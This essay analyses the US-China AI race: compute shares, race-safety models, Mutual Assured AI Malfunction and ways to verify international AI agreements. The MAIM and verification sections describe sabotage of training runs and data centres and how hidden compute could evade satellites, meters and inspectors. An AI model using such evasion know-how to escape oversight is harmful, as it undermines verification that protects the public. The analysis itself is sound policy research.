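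National totals of compute are still informative. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Kaplan thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and the main training run. Armed forces would also need it to run many copies of a finished model at once. But these totals can miss smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so the share counted in China is not the same as the share Chinese developers can use.

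### What each side says about the other

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies such as advanced chips. A month later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. It argued that China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces and monitor its own citizens.

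Much of the American assessment of China's AI capacity is based on what China calls military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian companies and universities. China's 2017 national AI plan applies this policy to AI. American officials tend to conclude that the Chinese military could use anything a Chinese company develops. The plan is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants but weaker evidence of how much companies cooperate, since governments often order companies to cooperate and get less than they asked for. Chinese planners could likewise infer that the American military could use anything an American company develops.

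Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against taking much comfort from this estimate, because China was investing heavily and catching up. Supporters of the controls can cite the low estimate as evidence that they are working, while opponents can cite the investment as evidence that they have pushed China into building its own industry.

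Chinese officials describe the same controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, said AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's 2019 defence white paper said its armed forces faced "risks from technology surprise" and were still far behind the world's leading militaries. If China's leaders believe this, they have a defensive reason to build up military AI, though the United States would find it hard to distinguish that buildup from preparation for an attack.

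These statements were made publicly to foreign and domestic audiences, so they reveal much more about what China wants others to hear than about how its leaders privately estimate American capabilities. The evidence is thinnest on their views of models that American companies have built but withheld. By early the next morning in Beijing, Jiqizhixin had published a detailed account of Kaplan's figures, calling it an undisputed fact that both Anthropic and OpenAI had private models well ahead of their public ones. People in China who follow AI are clearly paying attention, but no comparable evidence shows what the Politburo or the army concluded.

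Some Chinese commentators doubt that American companies mean what they say about slowing down AI. In an October column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (2026) writes that these companies make a show of slowing AI down while releasing one leading model after another. He is a press commentator, and his column does not represent an official position, but an official who shared his view would discount any promise of restraint from an American developer.

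She Zongming also disputes the American explanation for China's progress. By his account, three US government agencies and the leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of relying on distillation, here meaning training on the outputs of American models. If the accusation is right, China could do less alone than the three-month gap suggests, and the gap would widen if American companies cut off access to those outputs. He replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after those companies had strengthened their defences, and Moonshot credits the success of Kimi's previous version to its own designs. This is reasonable evidence that distillation doesn't explain all of China's progress, but it doesn't show how much distillation helped, because Chinese developers could have kept using outputs they had collected earlier.

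The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the general problem: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." For example, Washington sees its chip export controls as a way to keep a dangerous technology out of a rival's weapons, but Beijing sees them as a reason to make its own chips, which Washington then counts as a further threat. Jervis's security dilemma can arise without bad intentions on either side, though the public record does not rule them out in this case.

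### Does knowing more make a race safer?

The two countries would not always be safer if each knew how capable the other was, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as a biological weapon or a very capable AI system, that could cause a disaster for both.

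Each state starts with a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. State A's chance of winning is

*P*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*m*(*k*<sub>A</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where *k* is each side's performance and *m* is how decisive a lead is. When *m* is close to zero, the race is mostly luck. When *m* is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

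A successful winner gets 1, and both states get 0 in a disaster. If its rival wins and succeeds, a state gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity, or how much it minds losing. State A therefore chooses *s*<sub>A</sub> to maximise

*s*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *η*)*s*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>

More safety makes A's victory more valuable but less likely. If both states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*), or 1 if that is smaller. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when enmity is total (*η* = 1). It also covers races in which both know that one state is ahead. A gap of 1 means the leader could make its technology completely safe and still perform as well as a rival that spent nothing on safety.

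| Decisiveness (*m*) | Equal rivals | Capability gap of 1 | Capability gap of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% | Under 1% |

If two states discover they are level in a decisive race, they are in great danger, because each can gain a lot by cutting safety slightly more than the other. If they discover they are far apart, they are fairly safe, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the laggard is unlikely to win whatever it does. With a moderate gap, most or all of the danger comes from the laggard, which takes more risks to stay in the race.

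A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose one level of safety for every rival it might face. Better information lets it take more care when the gap is large but leads it to rush when the gap is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the two effects across all the capabilities the states might have. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. As the race becomes less decisive, the safety gained from discovering a large gap comes to outweigh the safety lost from discovering a small one.

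During the first race for a nuclear bomb, American scientists feared that Germany was close to building one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. The United States was in fact far ahead, so accurate information would have reduced the pressure, but it might have increased the pressure if Germany had been level.

Applying this to the United States and China requires a guess at *m*. So far, leads in AI have not been very decisive. American developers have been ahead for years, but Chinese developers have kept producing models a few months behind. On that evidence, the two countries would be safer knowing more about each other's AI capacity, and Kaplan's and Pachocki's disclosures were probably good for everyone. But AI does a growing share of AI research. If a developer with slightly better models could use them to pull further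 ahead each month, a small lead would become decisive, and learning that the race was close would be much more alarming.

A larger American lead may not be reassuring. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examines when a state that is behind will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap reduces this risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If the Chinese government learned that it was seven months behind instead of three, it might decide that it had lost the race, or that it had to take greater safety risks.

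Enmity can make more difference than information. Equal rivals with *m* = 4 face a 50 per cent chance of disaster under total enmity. If each valued a safe victory by the other at half the value of its own (*η* = 0.5), both would choose complete safety and the risk would fall to zero. Real governments won't respond this neatly, but the result suggests that reassurance about what the winner would do with its AI could be worth more than better estimates of who is winning.

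The basic model assumes that only the winner deploys the technology. This is a poor fit for AI, because a Chinese developer doesn't stop when an American one finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser affects safety. In that version, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. The model also has two states making one choice each, while in practice several companies in each country make new choices every month.

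### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that feared losing the AI race could try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this possibility may keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

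A state might begin sabotaging a rival's AI project by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and use missiles only if all this failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means and the motive for the milder steps, because AI projects are easy to damage and a rival's success could be disastrous for everyone else.

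The threat has to pass several tests before it deters anyone:

1. The rival notices the project before it produces a decisive advantage.
2. It recognises the project as a bid for dominance and not ordinary progress.
3. It can do enough damage to matter.
4. The project's owner believes that the rival would go ahead despite the risk of retaliation.
5. The owner believes that it would be left alone if it stopped.

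The first three can be combined into *q*, the chance that the rival acts in time and succeeds. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a state tempted to build a weapon, that the owner gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 40 if it is attacked. Deterrence again requires *q* to be above one third. But a loss of 40 means missiles and perhaps a war. If sabotage only ruins a few training runs, the loss might be 5, and *q* would have to exceed 80 per cent.

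If the rival had a 70 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 60 per cent chance of then stopping it, *q* would be 42 per cent. That would be high enough to deter if the rival threatened missile strikes, but far too low if it threatened cyberattacks. Mild sabotage, which a state might carry out, therefore deters only if it almost always works. Severe sabotage could deter with a much lower chance of success, but the project's owner may doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear-armed country over an AI project.

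Mutual assured destruction largely avoids the difficulty of judging what a rival is about to achieve, because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to act first, based on that judgment, so it has the weaknesses of preventive attack.

### Where would the red line be?

Critics of MAIM ask what exactly would trigger the sabotage. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, and none of those scores marks the start of a bid for dominance. A threshold set at a particular score would fail if a model was more useful than its score implied. Using AI systems' ability to improve themselves without human control as the threshold is closer to what people fear, but it would be hard to tell when it had been crossed, because developers already use AI for much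 of their research and the change is gradual.

To maintain MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance which AI projects they would regard as destabilising and how they would respond, so that ordinary uses of AI don't provoke an attack. The US-China dialogue on AI would be an obvious place to do this, but each side has reasons to be vague. A state that announced its limits would be telling its rival how far the rival could go without being sabotaged. If the state then let one violation pass, its later threats would be less believable.

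### Could a rival see the project, or reach it?

Kaplan's figures suggest that observing a rival's AI progress is harder than it seemed when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025. Outsiders did not know how good Anthropic's unreleased models were, and they overestimated the compute behind its public ones. A rival watching for an unusually large data centre might miss a breakthrough made with better algorithms in an ordinary one. It could recruit an insider instead, and American companies are probably easier to infiltrate than Biopreparat was. That would help China more than the United States, making deterrence less mutual.

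In *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) took Anthropic's statement as very bad news for plans that rely on monitoring compute, because many more data centres could produce a leading model if it needs fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the best could still have used more. He is right about the wording, but the statement does cover some models that advanced the frontier, so the concern stands in a weaker form.

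Smaller training runs also mean that a saboteur would have to hit more targets. Several American companies have models near the frontier, and each can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of the weights. Wrecking one data centre would delay its owner and cost it money, but would not erase the algorithms its researchers know. The United States also has about seven times as much compute as China, so it would have much more left after an attack of the same size. China might therefore have more reason than the United States to attempt sabotage, but less ability to carry it out.

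*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that regards deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, accepts part of this objection. It considers it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, but says deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while. It defends MAIM on the grounds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. A delay could be very valuable if developers used it to make their models safer, but would be worth little if each side used it to move its work out of the other's reach.

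### Escalation

The same paper names military escalation as the first problem with deterrence. If companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Companies already have good reasons to improve their security, since criminals and spies want to steal their models, so they could undermine MAIM without intending to.

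Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the charge of recklessness by saying that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks. They contrast their approach with calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, and argue that MAIM can prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". Their proposals include better cyber weapons, to give states an option short of missiles, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

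The reply is fair, since discussing a danger doesn't create it, but the comparison with mutual assured destruction is only partly reassuring. The Cold War rivals built warning systems and secure arsenals over decades, and still had several close calls. If states sabotaged each other's AI projects, accidents could also be mistaken for attacks. A training run can fail because of a software error, and a data centre can lose power in a storm. An owner told to expect sabotage might blame its rival and retaliate.

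The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 show that states use force to stop a technology, at least against a country with little ability to retaliate. They are poor evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other. Both have nuclear weapons, and each would have to expect retaliation against its own data centres. That makes an open attack unlikely unless one side believes the other is about to gain an irreversible advantage. Sabotage is more plausible, but it would deter nobody if kept secret, because the victim might not know why its project had failed.

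American companies have begun to offer restraint of a different kind. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Jiqizhixin, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If Chinese officials believed him, the delay would give them a little more time and a reason not to rush. They would find it hard to verify, because Anthropic can use its chips for other work in the meantime.

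## How much hidden AI capacity could inspectors detect?

To confirm that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, a Chinese inspector would have to find out what the company's known chips were doing and whether it was using any others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors need to check that each country uses its declared compute as it says it does, and that it makes no large use of undeclared compute, which includes hidden data centres and unreported work in known ones.

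These checks call for different methods, because even inspectors stationed in every declared data centre would not learn about an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which includes the training of leading models but excludes small users.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle establish compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

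| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Features built into AI chips** | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Jointly vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
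| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors re-run samples of declared work and check that it adds up to the total measured | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| **Whistleblowers** | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
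| **National intelligence** | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and governments already spy on each other. The three hardware layers are much less ready. Some AI chips already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. For example, nobody can reliably prove that a finished chip matches its published design.

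The sensor layer depends on accounting for how chips spend their time. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about a month at this data centre. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the owner would need more than 19 months to complete such a run in the unexplained time. But 20 data centres like this one would together have enough unexplained time for a run every month.

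Several layers help a lot if they fail independently. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64, while the three that rely on people would all miss it one time in eight. In practice the failures would be related, because a security service that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

Access to data centres can replace some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple version in which inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but a government would have to let foreigners into the buildings where its companies, and perhaps its army, run their best models.

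### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they use.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how much could be missing from such a count, using public data from Epoch AI. The calculation has four steps:

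1. Estimate the total sold. Epoch AI works this out mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and the total at the end of 2025 was 20.2 million.
2. Assign chips to owners, using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. This accounts for 15.7 million and leaves 4.5 million.
3. Divide up the remainder. About 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI treats as one group, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.
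4. Judge how many of these a more thorough search could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could trace many of them, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten call all these units "chips", but they are H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The missing million could be a million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s. The totals make sense only in this unit, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's holdings as about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

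Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, to specific buildings. It had looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and satellites could probably find many more.

If inspectors could account for all but a million H100-equivalents, no hidden cluster could be larger than that. The missing chips wouldn't show that a hidden cluster exists, because they could be spread across thousands of universities and small companies, or still be in boxes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. Outsiders who rely on financial reports can't account for the missing chips, but the owners may have nothing to hide.

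A limit of a million is also far too high to be reassuring, because it would allow for a secret cluster larger than any known one. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

Even this limit is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of Google's own chips at 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a range wider than the whole missing million. Its total for China leaves out smuggled chips, and it cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 there in 2024. Some of these may still be counted as belonging to their first buyers. The world's stock also tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026 and the same share stayed unaccounted for, the missing million would now be three million.

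Inspectors working under an agreement could do much better than Epoch AI. Owners would declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. If the tracking worked, any hidden stock would stop growing on the day the agreement took effect and would slowly become obsolete. Countries that expect to want an agreement therefore have a reason to start tracking early, while there are fewer chips to find.

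### What satellites can find

The main way to find chips that the count has missed is to search for the buildings that house them. How well this works depends mostly on the size of the site. The figures below are from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the power figures exclude most of the power used for cooling.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large power supply and cooling system |
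| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it all fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size can fit on 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower would make it unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. The detection threshold corresponds to 10 megawatts and comes from a single project that trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller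 sites.

They are less confident that inspectors could find a data centre that a government is trying to hide. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000.

Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, but taking them requires access to the other country's airspace, and they still show only the outsides of buildings. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to the American company xAI. The company had been offered permits for only 15. Electricity records can reveal sites that look ordinary from above, but a foreign government would need the power companies to cooperate.

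The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations aren't already known. In April 2025, the developer of a large site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. Images give only a rough idea of a site's capacity. Estimates for the Colossus data centre based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

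Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million at $15 per square kilometre and nearly $3 billion at $300. The United States has its own satellites and would not need to search every desert and mountain, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Once a search has identified the large sites, visiting them all is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though the estimate probably omits some in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts.

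### Following the electricity

Large clusters need so much electricity that power companies are bound to know about most of them. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts before cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that servers use 80 per cent of their rated power and that cooling adds 60 per cent. On those assumptions the cluster would draw about 160 megawatts, as much as 135,000 average American homes use. A newer Nvidia server rated at 14.3 kilowatts does the work of 18 H100s, so on the same assumptions a cluster of these servers equivalent to 100,000 H100s would draw only about 100 megawatts.

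Parshall is more interested in the opposite extreme, a training run spread over many small sites. He studies groups of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by AI safety researchers. Such a group uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about 20 times as much as a typical American home, so it would be obvious on a household meter. It would also stand out on a business meter of its own, because most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load.

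Power companies have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The provincial power company compared readings from different points in its network to locate the losses, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

Monitoring is much less useful when the chips share a meter with a larger business. Inspectors would then have to visit sites at random. If *k* of *N* possible sites contain chips, the chance that *n* visits miss all of them is roughly

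(1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to be worth checking. If 131 of them had chips, about 5,300 visits over two years would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those sites. The last column of the table covers a harder case, in which inspectors must also allow for small groups inside much larger businesses.

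| Size of training run | Sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, harder case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

All these figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips. For comparison, the US government's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The largest run is the easiest to catch because it needs the most sites, and finding any one of them exposes the project. Small runs take more inspections to rule out. This is a problem because, going by Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

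Inspectors might not need a 95 per cent chance of detection. In the earlier example of a state tempted to build a weapon, a chance above one third was enough to deter it. Reaching that level for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take only about 360 inspections a year. But Parshall warns that someone who expects huge benefits from a leading AI model will accept a higher risk of being caught, so the target should probably be well above a third.

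This method depends on inspectors being able to trust the meters, so it suits a government checking companies on its own territory. The United States could not rely on Chinese meter readings in the same way. It could ask to install its own meters, but an enemy could also use detailed readings from a national grid to choose which substations to attack. Parshall also covers only grid electricity.

### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

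Inspections of declared data centres raise the disclosure problem that has blocked other arms control agreements . In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described a way to check what a data centre has done without showing the inspectors its code, data or models. It has four steps:

1. While the data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings calculated from the code, data and model weights. They don't reveal the originals, but they would no longer match if anyone altered them.
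2. The owner later sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the commitments and run the other country's tests on them. The tests can stay secret too.
4. Only the results come out, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design and install the network devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. Adding new features to the chips would take years, and a rival would find them harder to trust because nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The network devices can use older and simpler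 chips, which the two countries could make together.

If the system worked, it would solve much of the disclosure problem for declared compute, much as the X-ray device did for missiles under the INF Treaty. Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to stay limited even then. There has been some technical progress since. Research from 2026 by Kimpson and colleagues, cited by Parshall, found that the rhythm of a data centre's power use can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one.

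Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware to make sure that nobody had bypassed the devices, so they would learn where the data centres were and roughly how large. That information would be very useful to a state planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would at least stop inspectors from learning about other weapons. The neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies, since it would handle both countries' most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

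A simpler proposed check might be enough for some sites. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, which would require them to examine the cables but not the code. Each group could then run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run.

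### What chip counts miss

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how an agreement could also limit such research. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that researchers had developed about half of those improvements with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cluster of eight is half the size of the smallest one Parshall tried to detect, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

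Many AI research ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. A secret project could collect promising ideas with very little equipment, but it would be easier to detect when it tried to use them to build a leading model.

Better algorithms also make chip counts less useful over time. Parshall uses an estimate that they currently cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and the inspections needed to catch a secret attempt would rise from about 2,600 a year to about 24,000. If limits on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same change would take nearly six years. Even partial limits on research could therefore keep hardware inspections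 practical for several more years.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce limits on research. Eight target secret projects, 12 target companies and other organisations that have declared themselves, five cover the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are ordinary, such as keeping records for inspectors. Others, such as software that monitors everything on a researcher's computer, could easily help a government suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

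For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks that read code and flag banned research without showing the code to a person. He also wants inspectors to review the methods used in large training runs. A secret project with only a few chips might try to use its discoveries in a large declared data centre, where an unfamiliar training method would attract attention. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared compute and methods don't explain, but they can test only the models they know about.

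To detect secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A data centre needs cooling engineers and equipment suppliers as well as researchers, and the draft treaty suggests interviewing all of them. Governments could also reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

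The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project known to 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one known to 20 has an 18 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure may be far too high for a closed state. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet its true scale stayed secret until Pasechnik defected.

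Scher estimates that the number of people able to advance the best AI models is in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to watch many of them. Such surveillance will help less as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project that once needed 200 people might then need 20 people and more chips. Detecting it would depend much more on finding its data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

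## Is an agreement stable if both sides could restart quickly?

Even if inspectors could find every hidden chip, a pause in AI development would leave both countries with the chips, people and methods to start again. Each would have to worry about how far the other could get before anyone reacted. Strategists first debated this problem in relation to nuclear disarmament, because a country that dismantles its bombs still knows how to make them. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, looks for the conditions under which disarmed states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that a rival might.

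### Could the ability to rebuild deter?

The writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries could agree to give up nuclear weapons and still deter each other. He reasoned that if one country broke the agreement and rebuilt its arsenal, the others would rebuild theirs, so the violator would gain nothing. Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) quotes his summary that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Schell wanted the agreement to permit preparations for making weapons and to define how ready each country could be.

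Schell also valued the delay. According to a 1984 review in Peace Calendar, he thought dismantling the weapons would put the world as far from annihilation as the time needed to rebuild them. But a country that can rebuild quickly deters violators better, even though it has less time to reconsider in a crisis. Schell hoped rebuilding would take about a month, according to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books. Lord Zuckerman, who had reviewed the book there, replied that no country could rearm that fast after getting rid of everything.

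Michael Mazarr's 1997 proposal for "virtual nuclear arsenals" partly avoids Zuckerman's objection. States would keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material but store them unassembled, so that they could put together a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Ford also describes a 1993 RAND study in which the major powers would keep a small number of finished weapons and the ability to rebuild many hundreds within months.

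The United States has done something similar on a smaller scale. Since the 1990s it has kept spare warheads in reserve while reducing the number it deploys, and in 2010 the Obama administration planned to replace some of the reserve with better factories. This is decent evidence that the ability to rebuild helps a government accept a smaller arsenal. It is little evidence about whether a government would accept having no weapons at all, because the United States kept plenty of finished weapons throughout.

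The economist Thomas Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with some. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) notes that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He argues that a responsible government would hide some and would have to assume that others had done the same. As soon as a major war looked likely, everyone would rush to rearm, and "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". The first country to rearm might bomb its rival's nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless the rival let people in to find and dismantle them.

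The three arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which their authors left implicit.

| | Speed | Visibility | Advantage of finishing first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Schell** | About a month, for everyone | Others notice in time to respond | Small, because the others soon catch up |
| **Mazarr** | Days or weeks, from stored parts | Others notice reassembly within days | Small, if the others' parts survive |
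| **Schelling** | Possibly weeks or less | Governments can hide material and preparations | Large, because the first weapons can stop the others from finishing |

If two states can rebuild their weapons equally fast, the one that starts second will be unarmed while the other is armed for as long as it took to notice the other had started, say ten days. Schell's argument holds only if ten days is too short for the first state to exploit its lead. Schelling thinks the first state could use that time to destroy the second's factories.

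The second state could protect its factories by scattering or hiding them, but inspectors need to know where they are. Schelling objects on similar grounds to Mazarr's proposal to store warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could disable the weapon by hitting the warhead, the missile or the route between them, and inspections would reveal where to aim. Missile defences would help by making the first few weapons less useful. Schell also wanted missile defences, according to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*.

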